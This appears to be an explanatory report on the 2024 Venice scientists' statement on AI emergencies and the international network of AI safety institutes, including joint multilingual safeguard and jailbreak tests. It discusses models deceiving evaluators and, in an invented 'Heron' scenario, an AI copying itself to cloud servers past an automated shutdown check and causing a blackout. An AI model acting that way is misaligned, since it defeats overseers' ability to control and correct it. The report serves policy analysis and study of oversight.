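# The Venice scientists' proposals for AI emergencies and the international network of AI safety institutes

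## What are the Venice dialogue and the network of AI safety institutes?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which scientists from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and what governments might do about it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the network") is a group of government bodies, from nine countries and the European Union, that study and test advanced AI. Neither group reports to the other. In September 2024 the scientists met in Venice and asked states to set up agreements and an international body to prepare for AI emergencies, to require developers to show that their systems are safe, and to support independent research on how to check those claims. The network held its first meeting ten weeks later, in San Francisco, but it was not a response to the scientists' requests,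 because governments had decided to create it before the Venice meeting.

### The scientists' dialogues

Four scientists convened both the first dialogue, in October 2023, and the Venice meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the Chinese internet company Baidu before he became a professor at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, runs the meetings. IDAIS states on its website that the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. At the time of the Venice meeting, the forum was a project of FAR.AI, an American non-profit research group. It has since become an independent non-profit, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Safe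 AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

At the second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed a set of red lines, things that an AI system must never be able or allowed to do, such as copying itself without human approval. The third dialogue, in Venice, focused mainly on how to enforce those red lines. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, lent its Venice building, the Casa dei Tre Oci, for the meeting. The scientists spent the first part of the meeting writing a consensus statement (the "Venice statement"). They then presented it to policymakers who joined the meeting, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland.

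Besides the conveners, the best-known participant was Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, another Turing Award winner, who had spent a decade at Google. Meaghan Tobin reported in the *New York Times* in September 2024 that he joined remotely. Two governance specialists also took part: Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. To explain why the group had met, Hadfield asked Tobin "who are you going to call?" if, in six months, somebody detects models that are starting to improve themselves.

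IDAIS lists 33 signatories of the Venice statement, not all of them scientists. Fu Ying, for example, is a former Chinese diplomat. Tang Jie is chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Sam Bowman works at the American developer Anthropic, so the dialogue is independent of the labs in its funding but not in its participants. Ong Chen Hui was a senior executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Kwok-Yan Lam directed the country's AI safety institute, which joined the network two months later.

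Published accounts disagree about some of the dates and places. The scientists held their first dialogue at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, as stated by both IDAIS and *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from CHAI, one of the event's partners. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024), by the editor of the Berggruen Institute's magazine, mistakenly places it at Bletchley Park. The mistake is easy to make because the British government opened its AI summit at Bletchley the day after the scientists published their first statement. IDAIS lists the event with the date 31 October, but that appears to be the date of publication, since CHAI's release of the same date says the meeting took place "earlier this month".

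IDAIS and Tobin both date the Venice dialogue to 5–8 September, while FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives 6–8 September. Both organisers describe a three-day event, so the longer range may include a day of arrivals. The statement is dated 8 September, and the group released it to the press on Monday 16 September.

### What an unofficial dialogue can and cannot do

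Diplomats call meetings of this sort Track II. In Track I, officials negotiate on behalf of their governments, as American and Chinese officials did on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that such talks should happen. Participants in Track II may know ministers well, but everyone understands that they are speaking in a personal capacity and do not represent a state. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers that appeared on the day the first IDAIS statement came out, uses this definition. Fynn Heide also co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so the guide is a fair indication of what the organisers of IDAIS hoped to achieve.

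They hoped that people with influence over AI in different countries would come to understand the risks better, and that their meetings would lead to formal cooperation later. The guide suggests that meetings could help, for example, if American and Chinese developers are each holding back from safety measures because they expect the other side not to reciprocate. Experts from both countries could weaken that expectation by saying publicly that they share the same worries. Guest and colleagues therefore advised organisers to publish a summary after each meeting and to encourage people to work out technical questions together instead of bargaining.

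A Track II meeting cannot commit a state to anything, so the signatures of Lam and Fu Ying did not bind Singapore or China. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is addressed to governments and proposes things that states "should" do or "should consider". Gardels compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, at which Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards, and he credits Pugwash with influence on several arms control treaties. The comparison suggests that such talks can contribute to treaties, but that this can take years. Governments signed the first of those treaties, the Partial Test Ban, in 1963, and they had to negotiate it themselves.

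"Personal capacity" also means different things in different countries. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government, on average, than Americans have to theirs. Their example was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a quasi-governmental developer funded by the central and municipal governments. Its director and its founding chairman both signed in Venice. Such ties may limit what Chinese participants can say. They may also make a Chinese signature a little more informative, since someone with these ties is unlikely to sign something the Chinese government strongly dislikes. Even if that guess is right, it suggests only that officials tolerate the proposals, which is much weaker than supporting them.

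Zhang Ya-Qin said in FAR.AI's press release that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference in writing policy. He may be right, but his remark is weak evidence because he was one of the conveners and named no law or regulation.

### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government-funded technical body that studies and tests the most advanced AI.

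The first term is "frontier model". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and for some narrower systems that could cause similar harm. The standard rises as models improve, so a frontier model of 2023 no longer counts as one.

The other term is "evaluation", which the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines as a thorough assessment of a system's properties that matter for safety. Evaluators ask whether a model would make it easier for an attacker to mount a cyberattack or obtain a weapon, and whether it could do wider social harm, such as through manipulation or bias. They test whether its safeguards withstand attack. They also look for abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving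 its operators or copying itself. In November 2024, for example, the British and American institutes reported on tests they had run on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. According to TIME, they found that users could "routinely" get round its safeguards.

The British government argued that governments should evaluate AI systems themselves because most evaluations took place inside AI companies, where no outsider could verify the results, and because tests touching on national security require secret knowledge that only governments have. It said that its institute was "not a regulator" and would neither declare any system safe nor take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. An evaluation can reveal a dangerous ability, but failing to find one does not prove that the system has none.

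Most of the other institutes follow this pattern. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, identifies research, testing and guidance as their three core jobs. It found that the European Union's AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, was the only member of the network with a regulatory role. The institutes were also small. In late 2024 the more established ones had about 20 to 30 staff, and most annual budgets were around $10 million, though Britain's was about £50 million.

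### How the first institutes arose

The British and American governments used the Bletchley summit, the meeting on AI safety that Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023, to present the first two institutes, though people often describe the institutes as products of the summit. Britain already had a Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that had spent four months learning to evaluate models. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced on 26 October that it would become a permanent institute, as the technology secretary told a House of Lords committee (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The UK government formally launched the institute on the summit's second day (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). It is called "the UK institute" here, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

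In the same week, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that it would set up an institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The department noted that the news coincided with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's visit to the summit. The US AI Safety Institute has since changed its name, so this report uses "the US centre" to refer to it under any name. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed with their own bodies in early 2024.

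At the summit, twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. On 2 November a smaller group of leaders met ten technology companies to discuss the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments that took part: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not on the list. Six months later, on 21 May 2024, the same eleven endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) at the next summit, and declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network". China's absence from the network thus goes back to the smaller meeting at Bletchley.

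### The ten members

Raimondo announced the network at Seoul, and in September 2024 she and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed its ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership differed slightly from the list of countries that signed at Seoul. Kenya joined although it had not signed there. Germany and Italy had signed but did not become members in their own right, though the EU's AI Office covers both. The US Department of Commerce announced that the US centre would be the first chair.

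Not all of the network's members had an AI safety institute. Shortly before the launch, CSIS noted that Kenya and Australia had yet to say whether they would create one, and that France had an evaluation programme, run by two research bodies, that did not have the official title. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) allowed for this by including both institutes "and government mandated offices" in its mission statement. The members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name in December 2025.

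### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Scientists hold the first dialogue at Ditchley Park and publish their statement on the 31st |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces the UK institute |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit; Britain launches its institute and the United States announces its own |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Second dialogue, in Beijing, proposes red lines |
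| 21 May 2024 | Seoul summit: ten countries and the EU declare their ambition to build a network |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Third dialogue, in Venice |
| 16 September 2024 | The scientists release the Venice statement |
| 20–21 November 2024 | The network holds its first meeting, in San Francisco |

(CSIS, writing in advance, expected the San Francisco meeting on 21 and 22 November. TIME has Raimondo addressing it on the Wednesday, which was the 20th, and the members dated their mission statement the 21st.)

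Governments announced the network in Seoul more than three months before the scientists met in Venice, so it cannot have been a response to the Venice statement. If anything, the statement was commenting on what governments had done in Seoul. Its signatories praised the two summits and the institutes that had come out of them, asked states to fund those institutes properly, and wrote that states "must go further than they do today".

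There is a stronger case that the scientists' first dialogue, in October 2023, influenced governments. Before Bletchley, it called for "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions", much like what governments announced seven months later. But Sunak had announced the UK institute five days before the scientists published their call, and neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul statement mentions it. Bengio was close to both efforts, since the British government had commissioned him to chair an international scientific report on advanced AI. Ideas could easily have passed between them, though the documents do not show that they did.

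The network could first have responded to the Venice proposals in its mission statement of November 2024. By then the governments had already chosen its members and had said at Seoul that they meant the network to advance the science of AI safety.

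## What exactly did the Venice scientists propose?

In a statement of about 1,300 words, the Venice scientists wrote that AI is likely to surpass human intelligence within decades, and that many experts expect this much sooner. They warned that losing control of such systems or using them maliciously could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that researchers do not yet know how to prevent this. They called AI safety a "global public good" because these risks are global. Economists use the term for something that benefits every country whether or not it helped to pay, such as the eradication of smallpox. If one country found a way to keep advanced AI under control and shared it, the others would benefit too, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others.

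### The order of steps

IDAIS first asked states to fund their AI safety institutes properly and keep holding summits. It then asked each state to create an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. Most institutes could not do this job as they stood, because it would require the power to give orders as well as advice. The scientists left open whether an institute could become such an authority or whether states should create a separate one.

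The scientists proposed that the national authorities next work together on a global contingency plan, an agreement on who does what in a severe AI incident. They also wanted states to build an international regime to stop anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe, but only "in the longer term". This is by far their most ambitious request, partly because it covers development as well as release. Even if a dangerous model is never released, thieves can steal it or its developer can lose control of it during testing. The scientists did not say how states would know when to build the regime.

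The scientists also asked states to cooperate on safety and keep that work separate from their competition over what AI can do. American and Chinese researchers could then share methods for controlling AI while their countries raced to build it. This separation may be hard to maintain, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

Most of the statement covers its three main proposals, which concern emergencies, safety assurance and verification research. The contingency plan is part of the emergency agreements. The long-term regime is not part of any of the three proposals, and the statement contains no design for it.

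### Two published wordings

There are two versions of these proposals. Gardels published one in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the official text. Most of the wording is identical, but the versions differ in three substantive ways.

| Subject | Version in Gardels | Official text from IDAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the research funds | Eventually "a third" of AI research and development | "A significant fraction" of global spending on it |
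| What a safety case must show | That the design achieves "a low probability of harm", in a transparent and explainable way | That the design is safe, through "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" |
| Checks on national regulations | "Eventual auditing" | "Auditing" |

The AGORA wording is the final one. On 18 September 2024 Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang Ya-Qin heads, reposted the Safe AI Forum's announcement as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). The post includes an "English original" that matches AGORA's copy and the official Chinese translation, and neither gives the figure of a third. On their own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers ask only for "more" funding. Gardels probably worked from a late draft, since his institute hosted the meeting and he wrote when it had "just concluded".

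The Chinese translation also helps clarify what an "authority" is. It uses the term "regulatory departments" for the national bodies, which would not fit the UK institute because the British government had expressly said it was not a regulator.

### Emergency preparedness

The scientists wanted states to agree on emergency measures regardless of when they expect advanced AI to arrive. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons for this approach. Experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, as well as any that officials judge less likely than 1 in 100,000 per year. Even a good forecast can mislead planners. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate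 a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend that governments work out what they would need to be able to do in many different emergencies, instead of preparing for the most likely one.

The main new institution in the Venice proposals is an international body (the "international emergency body") that would bring the national authorities together. It would help them write and audit safety regulations, and it would "ensure" that every state adopts a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires. Over time it could also set verification standards and use them to enforce the safety assurance framework in each country.

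"Ensure" is a strong word for a body with so few stated powers. The scientists described no membership rules, voting system or budget, and, as Futurism noted, they did not say whether the body would sit inside the United Nations. They expected states to enforce global standards themselves, possibly by closing their markets to developers in countries whose safety rules fell short. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) had already asked for this, with an international audit to decide which countries met the standards. The threat would only work on a country that needs foreign customers, so it would probably be weakest against the United States and China, whose developers have large markets at home.

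The Venice text also describes the minimum measures only briefly, but the Beijing statement helps explain the first, model registration. A national authority would keep a list of the advanced models in its territory. In Beijing the scientists had asked governments to register training runs too, if they exceeded a set amount of computing power or level of capability. A training run, the computation that produces a model, can take months, so registering it would let a government learn of a powerful model before it was finished.

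Disclosure means developers tell the authority what it needs to know about their models. Companies might resist this for fear of losing trade secrets. According to Tobin's *New York Times* report, reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science*, the group wanted governments to be able to communicate about risks without making companies share proprietary information with competitors.

A tripwire is an observable condition, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to act when it occurs. Some developers already make such promises, which Mengesha and colleagues call "if-then commitments". The developer names a dangerous ability (the "if") and the safeguards it will add once a model has that ability (the "then"), so nobody has to predict when this will happen. The Venice statement mentions "tripwires" but gives no example of an "if" or a "then". Tsinghua AIR's Chinese translation uses "early-warning trigger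 points" in one place and "early-warning mechanisms" in another, so the signatories were probably thinking of signs that danger is approaching, such as a test in which a model manages to copy itself. If states agree only on the signs, nobody is obliged to act when one appears.

The scientists also asked for incident reporting, but they didn't define an incident or suggest a deadline, and a working rule needs both. California's law, for example, gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

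Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on measures taken before a disaster. They compare these to fire-resistant building codes, and measures that limit the losses afterwards to fire escapes. The Venice proposals have much the same emphasis. Registration, tripwires and safety cases all apply before a disaster. The contingency plan is the main measure for responding to one, and the scientists said almost nothing about what it should contain. They made no proposals for recovery.

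### Safety assurance

Under the safety assurance framework, developers would have to show their national authority that their systems will not cross red lines. In the Beijing statement, IDAIS had said that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves without people's explicit approval and help, and that no system should act to unduly increase its own power. It also said that no system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

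Read alone, the Venice statement is vague about what the risks are, as Futurism complained, but it is less so when read with the Beijing list it refers to. A stronger criticism is that words like "unduly" and "substantially" are hard to turn into a test. The signatories seem to have known this, because they called for more scientific agreement on where the red lines lie.

By the time a model crosses a red line, it may be too late to act. The scientists therefore proposed early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels that suggest a model may be close to crossing one. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, while those above it would face much stricter checks. The proposal builds on "responsible scaling policies", in which some developers promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar scheme that the Shanghai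 AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" serve as early warnings and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, but that does not show that the idea came from it.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers have published very different thresholds, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. The Venice proposal also relies on testing to determine whether a model is above the threshold, even though the scientists wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee safety. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the model gets only the lighter checks, so a model that deceives its evaluators might escape the stricter ones.

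For models above the threshold, the developer would have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear power stations and aircraft. But according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which appeared a month after the Venice meeting, there was still little clarity about what one would look like for a frontier model.

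In Beijing, the scientists had listed rigorous testing as one way for developers to show that a model would not cross a red line, alongside quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. In Venice, they decided that testing was not enough. In the draft that Gardels printed, they asked for a low probability of harm, without saying how low. In the final text, they replaced this phrase with a request for a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists, again without giving a number. They also dropped the requirement that the argument be transparent and explainable, although scientists would probably not be convinced by an argument they could not follow.

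A number would not settle the matter anyway, because the argument behind it may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, who study the safety of critical systems, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where thorough and costly assessments failed badly. They argue that estimates of risk should include the chance that the assessment itself is mistaken. To see how much this can matter, suppose (with invented figures) that a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million per year. Reviewers are 99% sure that the reasoning is sound, but if it is flawed, the risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then

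0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times higher than the figure in the safety case. Nearly all of the risk comes from the 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed. So when the scientists ask for a "high-confidence" safety case, the confidence matters at least as much as the estimate.

The developer has to satisfy the national authority with its safety case, and the analysis has to convince "the scientific community". States "could" also require independent experts to approve the case for a model above the threshold before any further training or release, leaving the choice to each state. The scientists did not say whose view would prevail if the authority, the scientific community and the independent experts disagreed. They were firmer about audits, which they thought states "should" make compulsory before release. Independent auditors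 would need enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to check what the company says. The safety cases of the most advanced systems should also cover the company itself, including whether its staff have incentives to put safety first. The scientists also suggested giving AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public, like the duty that doctors and lawyers have.

The scientists did not think checks before release would be enough, because models increasingly interact with users and other AI systems in ways that are hard to predict. They suggested continuous automated assessment of how models behave, central databases of incidents, and reports on where critical systems use AI. They also wanted automated checks while a model is running, to confirm that the assumptions of its safety case still hold and to shut it down safely if someone uses it outside its intended setting.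 These checks would be much harder to apply to models that anyone can download, a problem the statement does not discuss. A user who runs a copy on their own computer may be able to remove the checks.

National frameworks could differ, but states should aim for "mutual recognition and commensurability". Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's approvals of a model, so the developer does not need a separate safety case for every market. Commensurability means that officials can compare countries' standards. The market penalty depends on commensurability, because a state cannot fairly exclude another's models for failing to meet a standard unless both agree on how to measure whether a model meets it.

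### Verification research

Countries need some way to check each other's safety cases before they can rely on them. The scientists proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for research on this and on AI safety more generally. The draft's figure of a third probably came from the Beijing statement, but there IDAIS had asked companies and government funders each to spend at least a third of their own AI research budgets on safety, which a company could do in its own laboratory. In the draft, independent funds would grow to a third of AI research and development. If the world spent $300 billion a year on such research (an invented figure), the funds would receive $100 billion, about 10,000 times the annual budget of a typical AI safety institute. "A significant fraction" is easier for governments to accept, but nobody can tell whether they have met it.

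The text is also inconsistent about who should pay for the research. In the summary, IDAIS says that governments and philanthropists should fund it, to keep it independent, but the detailed section includes corporations among those who should support it. Research could still be independent with corporate money if someone else controlled how it was spent, but the scientists did not propose such an arrangement.

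Researchers would first develop ways for states to confirm that a developer's test results are genuine and that the safeguards in its safety case are in place. These methods would need to protect privacy and trade secrets, since a developer has good reason to refuse a check that exposes its model to competitors or thieves.

Checks on other states would come later, and the scientists wrote only that the methods "may" make them possible. One state might want to know whether another is enforcing its safety assurance framework or has declared all its large training runs. The scientists suggested combining independent audits, software that records what developers have done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted researchers from several countries to develop these methods together and try to break them, because a state is unlikely to trust a method that only its rival has examined. They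 added that trusted verification had let states make agreements in the past despite geopolitical tensions, but they named no examples.

### An invented example

Suppose countries A, B and C have adopted the Venice proposals, and a developer in country A is training a model called Heron. The developer registers Heron with its national authority and tests it regularly. States have agreed that a model crosses the early-warning threshold for self-copying if it copies itself to another server in at least two out of ten attempts. Heron succeeds in three. The developer must now write a safety case, and country A may forbid further training until independent experts have approved it. The Venice statement does not specify who would choose the figure of two in ten. It is also unclear how the authority would learn of the result before an audit if the developer did not report it.

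The developer admits in its safety case that Heron can copy itself, but argues that Heron will never have the chance, because it will run only on the company's own servers and have no passwords for any others. The auditors inspect the company's records and find them accurate. The experts approve the case, and the developer releases Heron. The scientists did not say who would pay the auditors. If the developer pays, the auditors may be reluctant to upset their client.

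Country B recognises country A's approval, and an electricity company there starts using Heron alongside an AI agent from another developer. The company reports this to country B's authority because electricity is a critical system. The other agent then gives Heron the password to a cloud computing account in country C. An automated check is meant to shut Heron down if an assumption of the safety case no longer holds, but the check's designers expected passwords to come only from people, so it misses this one. Heron copies itself to rented computers in country C. The copies interfere with the electricity company's equipment, and part of a city in country B loses power.

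Heron has now crossed a red line, and incident reports reach all three authorities. It is unclear who should declare an emergency, because each authority is responsible for incidents within its own jurisdiction, and the developer is in country A, the blackout in country B and the copies in country C. The international emergency body could call the authorities together, but the scientists did not give it the power to declare an emergency or order a shutdown. Country A can make the developer switch off the original model, but that would not stop the copies. Only country C can order the cloud company to shut those down, and only if its laws already allow this. If country C then announces that it has found every copy, country B will have to trust that claim, unless researchers have by then developed the checks between states that the scientists hoped for.

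The global contingency plan should settle these matters in advance. Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model that its developer has not released copies itself to rented cloud computers. They think a government can work out, just by imagining such a case, who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. They also ran a pilot study, rating which government capabilities would be necessary in different AI emergencies. They judged that in some scenarios where people lose control of an AI, 12 out of 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government that lacked any one of them would fail. This is weak evidence, because they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and they call the results preliminary. But Heron's case suggests the same thing. If country C has no legal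 power to shut down the copies, it does not help much that everyone detected them quickly.

The scientists also did not say who should pay for the damage in country B, or who should compensate the cloud company's other customers if it has to switch off their computers too. They asked for funding for AI safety institutes and research, but did not propose a fund to cover the costs of an incident. Country B could threaten to close its market, but the scientists meant that penalty for states that do not comply with global standards, and country A complied with all of them.

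## How does the network work, and what has it produced?

The governments that founded the network gave it none of the powers that the Venice scientists wanted for the international emergency body. The network has no founding treaty, no budget of its own, and no authority over AI companies or its members. Between November 2024 and July 2025 its members ran three joint tests of AI models, mainly to find out why competent institutes get different results from the same model. In July 2026 they published a testing guide for other organisations.

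### The founding texts

The Seoul Statement of Intent, which the UK government published in May 2024, is about a page long. It lists steps that leaders "may" take, including sharing information about what models can do, creating tests and datasets together, and monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. The words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualify both the sharing of information about models and the exchange of tests. Governments would probably find those two steps the hardest, because the information often belongs to a company or concerns national security.

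The ten members agreed on a mission statement for their first meeting, in November 2024. It described the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as "a forum" and set four priorities. Members planned to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results, and to work towards common best practices for testing, possibly through joint tests. They also wanted to develop shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test, and to give countries at all levels of development access to information and technical tools. The statement qualifies each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" and limits all four to what is "in line with our mandates", so an institute that cannot demand access to a model at home gains no such power by joining. The priorities do not include monitoring incidents, which was on the Seoul list.

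Neither text requires members to share anything. For example, if the Japanese institute found that a new model could copy itself, the institute could keep the result secret without breaking a promise to the other nine members.

### Who runs it and who pays

The United States was the network's first chair. At the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce said that members would discuss in San Francisco how the network would be governed and structured, and when it would meet. Members have since met alongside academic conferences on machine learning, in Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026. They also planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. Kenya is not among the nine members that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists as attending the Vancouver meeting.

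In December 2025 Britain became "Network Coordinator". The British government did not say what this meant for the American chairmanship, or whether a coordinator has any powers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, Britain holds the role in 2026 and will use it to lead the writing of more detailed guidance. Three weeks before the announcement, Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) noted that the UK institute was already leading or co-leading many of the network's activities, so the title may simply have recognised existing practice.

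When the network launched, three governments, two foundations and a fund backed by AI developers and philanthropists announced separate contributions totalling more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, but the network itself had none of this money to spend. South Korea promised the most, $1.8 million a year for four years, though the $11 million total appears to count only the first year. The American share of $3.8 million was for a wider programme of AI work in developing countries that included this research. The network has no common fund, so it depends on the staff and computing power its members choose to lend it.

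### Why three institutes got different scores

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models, plus two as judges |
| Subject | Arithmetic, reading, knowledge | Safeguards, hacking | Fraud and data leaks, hacking |
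| Languages | English, with one test in 14 languages | Ten | Nine, for fraud and leaks |

In October and November 2024, staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They deliberately chose old public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, including GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems. They knew GSM8K was probably saturated, meaning that leading models score too highly on it to be told apart, but they were more interested in their own methods than in the model.

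Singapore first scored 89.9% on the arithmetic, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three teams had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to two small settings, which controlled how the scoring program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long the model's reasoning could be. If the program picks out the wrong text, or the model reaches the length limit before giving its answer, a correct calculation can count as a mistake. Once the teams had aligned their settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

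A six-point error on a school arithmetic test does little harm, but an error that size near one of the early-warning thresholds proposed in Venice could determine whether a developer had to write a safety case.

On the second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately prompted the model differently. The benchmark tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text doesn't answer, which show whether a model will invent an answer. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer improving their prompt. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The scores depend on the prompting, so none is the model's "true" score. The British figure is probably closer to what a casual user would see. The American one is probably closer to what the model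 can do in expert hands, which is usually what a government worried about a dangerous ability needs to know.

The American team also tested the model's general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it worked examples only in English, which may explain part of the gap.

### Do safeguards work in every language?

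For the second exercise, members tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Members translated these, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers then did the same in their own languages.

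Human reviewers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, with exceptions such as privacy, where English scored below the best of the other languages by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Jailbreaking was the biggest weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. Vij and colleagues ran the test only once in each language and had few reviewers for most languages, so smaller differences between languages may be due to chance.

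The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers about 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Its most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model explained what state the hair would need to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this because of the warning, while the human reviewer thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

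Human reviewers also face difficulties. Staff at Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested whether the model would respect copyright, but Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had nothing to refuse. This small example shows a problem for the mutual recognition that the Venice scientists wanted, because a country that accepts another's test results needs to know whose law the reviewers applied.

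Members also tested how well Mistral Large could hack, using the public benchmark Cybench and another that France had developed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports 800 attempts on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark, but gives no scores. Members found that agreeing on prompts in advance, which they had not done in November, made the results quicker to review. They warned against treating the exercise as evidence that either model was safe to release.

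### Testing agents

The third and largest exercise concerned agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not list the United States as a participant, although the testers used the US centre's version of Cybench.

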